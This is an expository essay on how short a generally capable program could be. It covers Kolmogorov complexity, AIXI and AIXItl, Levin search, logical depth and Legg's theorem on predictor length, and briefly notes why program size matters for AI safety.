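# How Short a Generally Capable Program Could Be, and What That Means for AI Safety

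## What is being measured when a program is called short?

A generally capable program is one that can learn or perform most of the intellectual tasks people can, in settings it was not specifically written for. How short such a program could be is a question in theoretical computer science with practical consequences for AI safety. A program of a few kilobytes would be easy to copy or hide in an ordinary file, hard to keep from anyone who wanted it, and easier to move unnoticed than one that fills a rack of disks. Rules that restrain dangerous AI by limiting computing power also depend in part on how short the program could be.

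The candidates for the size of a general intelligence lie very far apart. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s and that is, in theory, the best possible learner across all computable environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists descriptions of AIXI that run to 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages, and the central formula takes up only a few lines. Another candidate is the kind of large language model now in use, which stores what it has learned as billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. A model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each occupies 400 gigabytes. A page of text holds about three kilobytes, so the two candidates differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. The two lengths measure different things, because the formula is a definition for people to read and the weights are data for a computer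 to process.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Comparing lengths requires a unit and a fixed way of writing programs down. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, supplies both. Its central quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity of an object: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. With U for the computer, p for a program and x for the output,

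K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion bits, because there are only enough short programs to produce a small fraction of the possible records. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows that fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c strings of n bits can be compressed by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

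We therefore cannot assume that a 400-gigabyte file of weights has a short equivalent. But Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces one object exactly, whereas a generally capable program only has to behave well enough, and many different programs might do that. A particular model's weights could be almost incompressible even if an unrelated program of a few kilobytes had the same abilities. Compressing the weights gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest program with those abilities, but not a lower bound.

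Lower bounds are hard to establish, since no program can compute K for every string. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program M could do it. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, apply M to each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. This second program consists of M, a few fixed instructions and the number B, which takes only about 2 log B bits to write. If M and the instructions took a million bits and B were two million, the second program would be about 43 bits over a million. It would then print a string whose shortest program is more than two million bits long, which is impossible. In practice, then, the sizes people quote are upper bounds. Someone produces a working program, and the true minimum is that length or less.

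### The added constant

The definition mentions a fixed computer, and a different choice of computer, or of programming language, gives a different number. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses interpreters. Because V is universal, it can run an interpreter for programs written for U. Putting that interpreter in front of any U-program gives a V-program with the same output, longer by the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on x. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python, where the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every string. He adds that this amount may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

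The size of the constant matters a good deal here. Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from different reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded in a 1965 paper, in a passage reproduced in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004), that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is for practical purposes a single number. He was surely right about a novel of some three million characters. But *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant can in practice be arbitrarily large, and that it greatly affects estimates for short strings.

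The same program can be thousands of bits longer in one language than in another. Binary lambda calculus is a minimal programming language whose programs are strings of bits. Its universal machine takes 232 bits (29 bytes) when written in binary lambda calculus itself, 4,168 bits (521 bytes) as an executable file by the programmer Justine (2022), and 5,200 bits (650 bytes) in C, as an entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. This spread of about 5,000 bits lies between the hundreds that Kolmogorov hoped for and the tens of thousands he thought could be ruled out.

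The 5,000 bits are less than two parts in a billion of a 400-gigabyte model, but more than half of the total if the claim is that general intelligence fits in one kilobyte (8,000 bits). The C version is also short only for a reader who already has a C compiler, which is itself a program of many megabytes.

The theorem also allows rigged languages. One could define a language in which the single bit 1 means "run this particular 400-gigabyte model". The model's length in that language is one bit, and the constant absorbs the 400 gigabytes. An estimate in kilobytes therefore means very little without a named language and reader.

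### What "generally capable" means

Intelligence needs a definition too, and the best-known formal one is Legg and Hutter's. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

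The measure adds up the agent's performance over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting is a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

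Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that only keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and then usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. A programmer could write such an agent in a few dozen lines of code. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

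Nobody can compute the measure, because it contains K, which is uncomputable. It also depends on the reference machine more heavily than K does, because adding a constant to K multiplies an environment's weight by a factor. A shift of ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter concede that switching machines can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

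Υ also poorly reflects what people do, because simple environments dominate the sum, whereas most human work requires detailed knowledge of one complicated world. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Υ is therefore a reasonable measure of the ability to learn but a poor measure of knowledge, so the working definition of a generally capable program refers to the tasks people can do.

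Finally, Legg and Hutter deliberately designed Υ to ignore how much computation an agent uses. Other researchers, including Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Pei Wang, had written limits on speed or resources into their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that we do not judge intelligence this way, since we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an unfeasibly large table. If the machine succeeds across a wide range of environments, they do not care how. This is defensible as a definition of intelligence, but anyone asking about the size of a program also has to consider how much computation it takes to run.

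### Length against running time

Let k(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that reaches an intelligence of at least x using at most y steps of computation. Raising x never lowers k, because any program that meets the harder standard also meets the easier one. Raising y never raises k, because any program that works within the smaller budget also works within the larger one.

Chess shows how a program's length trades off against its running time. A program containing only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end would fit in a few kilobytes and play perfectly, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. At the other extreme, engineers have stored the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Looking up a result is almost instant, but the tables fill many terabytes. Block's conversation machine is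 a vastly larger table of this kind. Playable chess programs fall between these extremes, using some stored knowledge and some search.

Using blind search to shorten a program can make it much slower. Suppose the last n bits of a working program are replaced with a loop that tries all 2^n possible endings until one passes a test. Apart from the space the loop and the test take up, the program is n bits shorter, but it can be up to 2^n times slower. That factor is about a thousand for ten bits and about 10^90 for three hundred, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity treats length and time in the same way. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain, it adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the time counts the same as adding one bit. Legg and Hutter remark that we would not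 usually call a very short algorithm with an enormous running time simple, and they suggest Levin's version as a computable substitute for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity in a practical intelligence test.

Blind search is also the way of recovering missing bits that takes the most computation. Learning them from data, as a language model does from text, can take far less, but then the program's measured length depends on whether the data is counted.

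### Four lengths

Depending on what one counts and what one treats as free, the size of a generally capable program can mean at least four things.

| Length | What counts | What comes free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-time length | The program | Running time and memory | A program that approximates AIXI by brute force |
| Learning-program length | The code that learns | Training data and a feasible amount of computation | The source code that defines and trains a language model |
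| Finished-system length | Code plus weights or other stored knowledge | A computer to run it on | A 400-gigabyte model, ready to answer questions |
| Add-on length | The bits the receiver lacks | Everything the receiver already has | A short script that downloads a model and starts it |

The unlimited-time length is the value at which k(x, y) settles as y grows without bound. It cannot exceed the finished-system length, because a program that works in a feasible time also works with unlimited time. But we can infer almost nothing about the other rows from a small value, because making a program slightly shorter can make it take far longer to run. The learning-program length can also mislead. The code that trains a language model may be compact, but it produces nothing useful without an enormous body of text and a great deal of computation, so someone who steals only the code has not stolen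 a capable system.

The add-on length has a formal counterpart in conditional complexity, which Bédard defines as the length of the shortest program that produces x when the computer also has some other string z at hand:

K(x | z) = min { length(p) : U(p, z) = x }.

K(x | z) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, because a program can always ignore z. By the chain rule, the complexity of z and x together equals the complexity of z plus the complexity of x given z, up to a small error term. If a 20-kilobyte file turns an existing model into a dangerous one, the dangerous system is still hundreds of gigabytes long, and the receiver already had nearly all of it.

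### What the reader already has

What counts as simple depends on the description language, so *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information someone has. The paper measures how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, where a pointer is any string from which someone with that vantage point can recover the information.

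Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. The longest pointer is the play written out in full, at well over a hundred thousand characters. A compressed file is shorter, but the reader needs the program that unpacks it. A 28-character command that fetches the play from a website is shorter still, and works for anyone with a Unix command line and an internet connection. The shortest is the 14-character phrase "Text of Hamlet", which is enough for a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy.

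A program's length also depends on the vantage point from which it is measured. Ebtekar and colleagues model the vantage point as a universal computer with access to a large store of background data, such as a snapshot of the local disks and the World Wide Web, and prove theorems about prediction from there. On such a computer, a short program can download a Python interpreter, software packages, open-source code and datasets, and assemble them into a state-of-the-art predictor. The predictor is perhaps a few hundred characters long when measured there, but it has its full length on a machine with no network connection and empty disks.

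Access to more data does not always shorten the pointer. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. It contains the source code of any program that fits in one book, but it is useless as a source because directions to the right book would be as complex as the book itself. A store of data helps only if its contents favor things worth finding. The web, for example, contains *Hamlet* but almost none of the possible gibberish of the same length.

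What can be found from a given vantage point also depends on how much running time is allowed. The transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, is a short download today but looks inaccessible from the vantage point of 1960. However, its inventors developed it through mathematical reasoning and experiments on older data, so a searcher with unlimited computation could in principle have found it much earlier. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that perhaps even Plato could have done so. No amount of computation would have given Plato the readings of modern telescopes or the unpredictable developments in later art and politics. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of the transformer is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

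## How short is the program if running time does not matter?

If running time is unlimited, a programmer can leave nearly all knowledge out of a program and have it search instead. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is the extreme case, because at the start it assumes only that some program produces whatever it observes. Its definition fits on one line, and *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) states it and explains how to approximate it.

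### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI predicts what its environment will do by considering every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), drops those whose output disagrees with what has happened so far, and takes the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, extended to environments that react to the agent's actions.

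The method needs very little data. Suppose an N-bit program produces a stream of bits, and the predictor always picks the next bit with more weight behind it. Each time the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that were also wrong, and those drop out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (provided no program is the beginning of another), so after k errors at most 2^(−k) is left. The true program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−N), so k cannot exceed N. The predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 errors on a stream from a 1,000-bit program, however long the stream runs. Veness and colleagues prove a similar bound for environments that involve chance. The expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the whole future, are at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 693 if the environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long.

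AIXI then has to plan. It looks m cycles ahead and lists every possible action, every response to that action, every next action, and so on. Working back from the end, it averages over the responses with the weights above and assumes that it will choose the best action whenever its own turn comes. In symbols,

a_t = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_t + … + r_(t+m)] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The maxima are over the actions from cycle t to cycle t+m, and the sums between them are over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last sum is over every program q that outputs exactly that history when given those actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

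Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the record, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, the left lever pays 1 each time. The right lever pays nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer. With one round to go, the left lever has an expected reward of 1 and the right lever 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten rounds to go, pulling the left lever every time earns 10. Pulling the right lever once reveals which program is true, and the agent can then use the better lever for the other nine rounds, for an expected total of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2. AIXI therefore tries the right lever first, even though its formula has no separate rule about when to explore.

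*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI's top score on Legg and Hutter's measure is an average across environments, so another agent may do better in any particular one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI may never learn to act optimally in its actual environment, although added exploration can help.

Starting from nothing has another disadvantage, which Hutter (2003) illustrates in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* with the example of a robot. The robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn about recharging. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, and those would make its program longer.

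### AIXItl

AIXI is not a program, because computing its weights would require determining which programs eventually produce the observed history and which run forever without doing so, and no program can do this in every case. An upper bound on the length of a generally capable program with unlimited running time therefore has to come from a computable approximation of AIXI.

Hutter's approximation is AIXItl, which limits the search to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, whereas AIXI's mixture consists of candidate environments. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, the programs that exaggerated most would win, so a candidate needs a proof that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. The algorithm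 runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs that some candidate never overestimates.
2. Discard candidates longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining candidate on the history so far, and stop any that takes more than t steps.
4. Carry out the action that comes with the highest estimate, read the environment's response and start the next cycle.

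Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well, by this measure of provable estimates, as every candidate within the limits that has a proof of length l_P or less. The program is a fixed piece of code plus the three numbers l, t and l_P, so its length grows only with their logarithms. An l of 1,000 takes 10 bits to write and a t of one trillion takes 40. Far larger limits can add little to the length, because an expression such as 10^(10^100) is short. However, Shane Legg has proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

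Hutter infers that if any program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, given more time by a very large constant factor. But the inference covers only programs whose reward estimates can be proved, and Hutter acknowledges that a good program might have no such proof, or only one longer than l_P. Today's large neural networks come with no proof of this kind. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes stronger computable agents of the same type.

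Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, 2^l is about 10^301. A computer running since the Big Bang at 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would have completed about 4 × 10^35 operations. Even if each candidate took a single step, that would be enough to finish one cycle only if l were at most about 118 bits. A computer a thousand times faster would raise this limit by ten bits. The universal machine of binary lambda calculus alone takes 232 bits.

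The search for proofs takes even more computation. Hutter estimates that this set-up time is on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P), where l_P is the maximum proof length in bits, and proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. If l_P is 10,000 bits, there are about 10^3010 strings to check, and each takes up to 100 million steps.

Hutter's decryption example shows how little the theory of AIXI accounts for computing time. Given a public key and messages encrypted with it, AIXI needs very little information to learn to read them, because the rule for decrypting a message can be stated in a few lines. But one of those lines requires the prime factors of an enormous number. AIXI's definition ignores the computation needed to find them, while AIXItl could find them only during an impossibly long set-up.

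### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s, applies blind search to individual problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, introduces it with the case of two algorithms for the same problem. Someone who does not know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does this with all programs at once and gives each program a fraction 2^(−length) of the time.

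*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a schedule for searching through programs on an ordinary computer. The computer starts with a budget of t = 2, runs every program of up to log t bits for t · 2^(−length) steps and checks the outputs, then doubles t and repeats. If some n-bit program solves the problem in time T, the search takes time on the order of 2^n · T. If T is one second, the search takes about 12 days for a 20-bit program, 34 years for a 30-bit program and 10^301 seconds for a 1,000-bit program.

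The check is essential because an arbitrary program can output anything. A factorisation is easy to check by multiplying the factors, but a policy for acting in the world is much harder to check. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to tasks that involve chance. The searcher has to run a policy several times to tell whether it is good, and those runs also count towards the time allowance.

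Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* does not need the fast check. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and finishes within a certain time. According to *The New AI*, this brings the slowdown factor as close to 1 as one likes but adds a fixed delay at the start. The delay may be long enough to make the method just as impractical.

### Testing every program

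Search code is short, which suggests that a generally intelligent program could be short too. A search program could run every program up to some length on a test of intelligence, allow each a fixed number of steps, and return the one with the best score. If a generally capable program exists within those limits and the test scores it above the others, the search will find it. The search program needs an interpreter, a loop, a step limit and the test. The first three take perhaps a few hundred bits in a minimal language, so the test accounts for most of the length.

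The test also has to be computable, and its full text counts towards the total. Legg and Hutter's measure is not computable because it contains K. A tester can avoid calculating K by generating environments from random programs in a minimal language, since shorter programs turn up more often. Legg and others have built a working test this way with Brainfuck, a language of eight commands. John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a Brainfuck interpreter of 829 bits, so a test like this might add only one or two thousand bits to the search.

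A high score on such a test would not prove that a program is generally capable. *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)* (Warren Smith, 2006) shows that for any test of the kind it defines, some program does as well as possible on that test and as badly as possible on another. The proof takes a program that is excellent at the first test and adds a few instructions that recognise the second test's problems and answer them wrongly. A search that uses only scores on the first test cannot distinguish the altered program from the original.

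One could instead write a test of the work people actually do, but it would have to include a lot of information about the world, such as languages, tools, and what counts as a job well done. That might make the test far longer than the rest of the program.

That objection is weaker against a program that keeps learning while it works, because the environment supplies the scores. AIXI receives its rewards this way, as does Smith's "uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence" (UACI). In Smith's set-up, one algorithm poses problems and another marks the answers. The UACI considers a new candidate program in each round and replays past problems to estimate how the candidates would have scored. It switches whenever one would have done better than its current choice. It can spend half its time running the best program so far and half searching. On every test of this form, it scores at least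 as well in the long run as any competitor that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length).

Hutter points out that we can give AIXI any background knowledge as its first observation. If z is that knowledge, the bound on AIXI's prediction errors falls from about K(μ) ln 2 to about K(μ | z) ln 2, so a program that receives a library at the start has much less left to learn. The library counts towards the unlimited-time length if the program has to be capable as soon as it starts running, but not if it only has to be able to learn.

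Smith calls the code length of a UACI "remarkably small" and says that it is not difficult to write one out in full in C or Scheme. Like AIXItl, a UACI takes time exponential in the length of the program it has to find. Smith describes the work as largely a rediscovery of Hutter's ideas, but adds an argument that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. An N-bit secret key in effect selects one of 2^N encryption programs, so a method that could always find the right N-bit program from examples in much less than 2^N steps would break ciphers that cryptographers believe to be secure. Learning could still be fast when the program has a helpful structure, and Smith hopes that practical versions will exploit this. But a method needs either code for exploiting such structure or data from which to learn how.

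### Sizes people have given

In informal discussions, one person estimated that AIXItl would fit on a page, and another estimated that it would take about 300 lines of code. A page is about three kilobytes, or 24,000 bits, and 300 lines of 40 characters come to 12 kilobytes. Neither figure includes the programming language, which supplies operations such as finding a maximum. AIXItl also needs a system of first-order logic, a checker for proofs in that system, and a definition of a universal computer written in the logic. These may well take more space than the search.

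Measuring program length in a minimal language would give a better answer, but nobody seems to have published a count for AIXItl or any universal predictor. Tromp's results show how compact the parts can be. For example, a program that prints the sequence marking which numbers are prime takes 167 bits in binary lambda calculus. A plain search over all programs with a sampled test could plausibly fit in a few thousand bits, which is under a kilobyte, but this is a guess until someone writes the program.

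The largest figure commonly cited is three megabytes, the size of a compiled copy of Monte Carlo AIXI, the program that Veness and colleagues built. This is a poor guide to how short a generally capable program could be if running time did not matter. Almost all of the three megabytes is fast mathematical libraries, and Monte Carlo AIXI, unlike AIXItl, would not become generally capable even with unlimited time.

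### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues replaced both halves of AIXI with methods a computer could run. Planning in full takes too much computation even when the environment is known. With 4 actions, 10 possible responses and looking 20 cycles ahead, there are 40^20, or about 10^32, futures to consider. Monte Carlo AIXI samples some of these futures at random, taking more samples for the actions that look promising. Go programs of the time also used this method, called Monte Carlo tree search.

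For prediction, it replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. An efficient algorithm can average over an enormous number of these trees at once. The mixture still favours simple models, as Solomonoff's does, but leaves out most of the programs that made AIXI universal.

Without knowing the rules, the agent learned from experience to play several small games, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. It came close to the best possible play in most of them. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only part of the maze, it improved with practice but remained well short of good play. Veness and colleagues had asked whether the theory of AIXI could lead to a working algorithm at all, and these results showed that it could.

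Veness later said that, given a reasonable amount of data, the agent can exploit only very simple structure, and that without such structure it does little better than learning by rote. A user who had tried the program doubted that a century of faster computers would let it tell two faces apart in photographs. Veness replied that faster computers would improve the program significantly, but he agreed about images and added that its mixture would never come near the full power of Solomonoff induction.

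More recent work has mostly refined the theory. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching exhaustively over future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) builds on this work and repeats the result that, under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) finds some of those assumptions unjustified and gets a similar guarantee without them by having the agent act at random a small part of the time. The paper's agent, AIQI, predicts the value of its actions directly, without modelling the environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still treats practical approximation as an open line of research, citing Veness and colleagues.

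Other researchers have tried to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. A trained network predicts quickly because training has already done much of the search, but it has to store the results as weights, so its size is a finished-system length.

### Logical depth

If running time does not matter, the shortest program is probably a few kilobytes at most, but nobody could build a computer on which it would do anything useful. Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, barely penalizes such long running times. Searching through all 1,000-bit programs adds only about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to the score, even though the whole observable universe could not perform that computation.

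Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed a measure called logical depth that separates a program's length from its running time. He explains it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Roughly, an object's depth is the time needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. More exactly, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits.

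A trillion zeros are shallow because a loop prints them quickly, and a record of coin tosses is shallow because copying it out is fast. The tables of perfect play for chess endings are probably deep. A short program can generate them from the rules, but only after a long computation, and any program that prints them quickly must contain most of the tables. Bennett warns that such judgements are hard to prove, because computer science has few proofs that a result could not be computed faster.

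Bennett also defines a class of "ambitious" objects. An object is ambitious if a computer that receives it as input starts a long computation that eventually ends, as with the source code of AIXItl. An ambitious object determines a computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out, and it may be quite shallow. The weights of a trained model, by contrast, are the result of a long computation. If there is no quick way to get from the training code and data to the weights, they are deep relative to the code and data.

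Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution, which will not soon turn into a culture of bacteria by itself. It does so easily once a single bacterium is added, because the bacterium already contains the results of a very long history and only has to copy itself.

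Hutter raises a related doubt about his own approach. Evolution has performed an enormous amount of computation, and our genes may store results that guide human reasoning and that no short algorithm could recompute in a reasonable time. If so, Hutter writes, it would be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of intelligence.

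## Does a more capable program have to be longer?

With unlimited running time, a few kilobytes of code can search for almost anything. But Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This seems to imply that a more capable program has to be longer.

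The theorem concerns one task, guessing the next bit of an endless sequence that some program generates. A predictor reads the bits so far and outputs a guess. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and sets no limit on how many mistakes it can make before that point.

### The opposite sequence

For every computable predictor, there is a sequence of bits on which it is always wrong. The first bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess when given no data, and each later bit is the opposite of its guess when given all the bits before it.

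Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, a simple pattern, but this majority rule gets every bit of it wrong. An alternation rule, which starts with 0 and then always guesses that the next bit will differ from the last, learns the sequence after one mistake. But the alternation rule gets every bit of 1111… wrong, and the majority rule learns that sequence easily. We could combine the two by following whichever rule has made fewer mistakes, and the majority rule when they are tied. The combined predictor learns both sequences, but it also gets every bit wrong on a sequence that begins 1001110.

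Guessing at random does not help the predictor much, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

A program for the opposite sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for running it and flipping the result, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

### Legg's theorem

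Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. We also know that the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c covers the extra instructions. It follows that

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be at least about a million bits long.

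Legg also shows that a length of about n is enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one that agrees with the record so far. Some programs stall and never print another bit, and there is no general method for identifying them. The predictor therefore has a built-in number h, the number of these programs that go on printing forever. To guess bit k + 1, it waits until h programs have printed that many bits. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that never stall get that far, so the predictor eventually follows a correct one. Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) bits, which is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000, plus the fixed code. No general method can calculate h, so for large n we know that such a predictor exists but cannot write it out.

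Some very complex sequences are easy to learn. If a 400-gigabyte file repeats forever, a short program that looks for repetition will learn the sequence, even if the file is incompressible. The theorem requires long predictors only because p has to learn every sequence up to complexity n, including the hardest to learn.

Legg concludes that the sequences that need long predictors are "practically impossible to compute", because a single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence whose n-th bit some program can print within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the bits seen so far. The 2^n limit is about 10^30 steps for the hundredth bit and 10^90 for the three-hundredth, and a faster-growing function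 could replace it.

This is why the theorem does not conflict with the short programs of the AIXI family. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can run it and flip its predictions. AIXItl, the version with limits on length and time, is computable, and an environment could always do the opposite of what it predicts. But that environment would have to run AIXItl at every step, which takes far longer than the t steps that AIXItl allows each candidate program.

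The theorem also has versions that count running time. Under Levin's complexity measure, which combines program length and running time, a predictor that can learn everything up to a high complexity must itself have high complexity, so it must be long or slow.

### Do such sequences occur in the world?

One answer is that such sequences do not occur in nature, because no natural process computes enough. A process that produced one bit a second would need more than 2^300 steps for a single bit after five minutes, and no physical system we know of could keep that up. The case is even clearer for Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that approximating it well enough to flip its predictions would require waiting for the slowest programs of the relevant length to stop. Even very small programs can run for an extremely long time before stopping. Among Turing machines (simple idealised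 computers) with five internal states, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. One known six-state machine stops only after more steps than an exponential tower of 2s whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that a sequence built by flipping Solomonoff induction's predictions is "natural", in the sense that a computable random process might produce it.

The other answer is that practical predictors do face opponents that contradict every guess, because these predictors have little computing time. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed in 1963, flipping a predictor's guesses takes hardly more computation than making them. An opponent with a copy of someone's rock-paper-scissors program can run it before each round and beat it every time. The same could happen to a trading program or a filter for malicious email.

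Opponents like this exist, but I would not infer much from them about program length, because a longer program also has an opposite sequence, and an opponent who has the code can compute it. Keeping the code secret, using more computation than the opponent, and moving at random all help more than making the program longer.

### Information already in the code

Legg's theorem is about the worst case. Ebtekar and colleagues ask how much one program can gain over another on the data that actually occur. They compare against Solomonoff induction run from an information vantage point, meaning that it has access to all the information the observer already has.

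They score predictors by log loss. The predictor gives a probability for each bit, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Giving the right bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1, and giving it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15. For any data x and any rival predictor with code p, the theorem is that

loss of the ideal − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

I(p : x) is the information about the data x that the rival's code p adds to the vantage point, measured as the number of bits by which having p would shorten a description of x.

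Suppose x is next year's results in a thousand evenly balanced matches. The ideal predictor's loss will be about 1,000 bits. A program with the results written into it would have zero loss, but its code would contain about 1,000 bits of information about those matches. Length alone gives a program no advantage over the ideal predictor, because padding the code with random numbers unrelated to the results would not help it predict them.

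A second theorem rules out creating the information. Suppose a design program of r bits, with access to the vantage point and a source of random numbers, writes a new predictor. On average, the new predictor's code can add at most about r bits of information about the data. The chance of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a thousand for ten bits. An engineer can therefore build everything she knows into an AI system, but not knowledge of next year's results. Levin argues in *Forbidden Information* that, similarly, nobody can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence, even by informal reasoning.

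Both theorems leave out running time. The ideal predictor has unlimited computation, but real programs don't, so they can differ enormously in ability even when they contain the same information. Tables of perfect play for chess endings, for example, save a great deal of computation but add no information to the rules. In practice, a longer program can be better because it stores facts that nobody could derive or results that would take too long to derive again.

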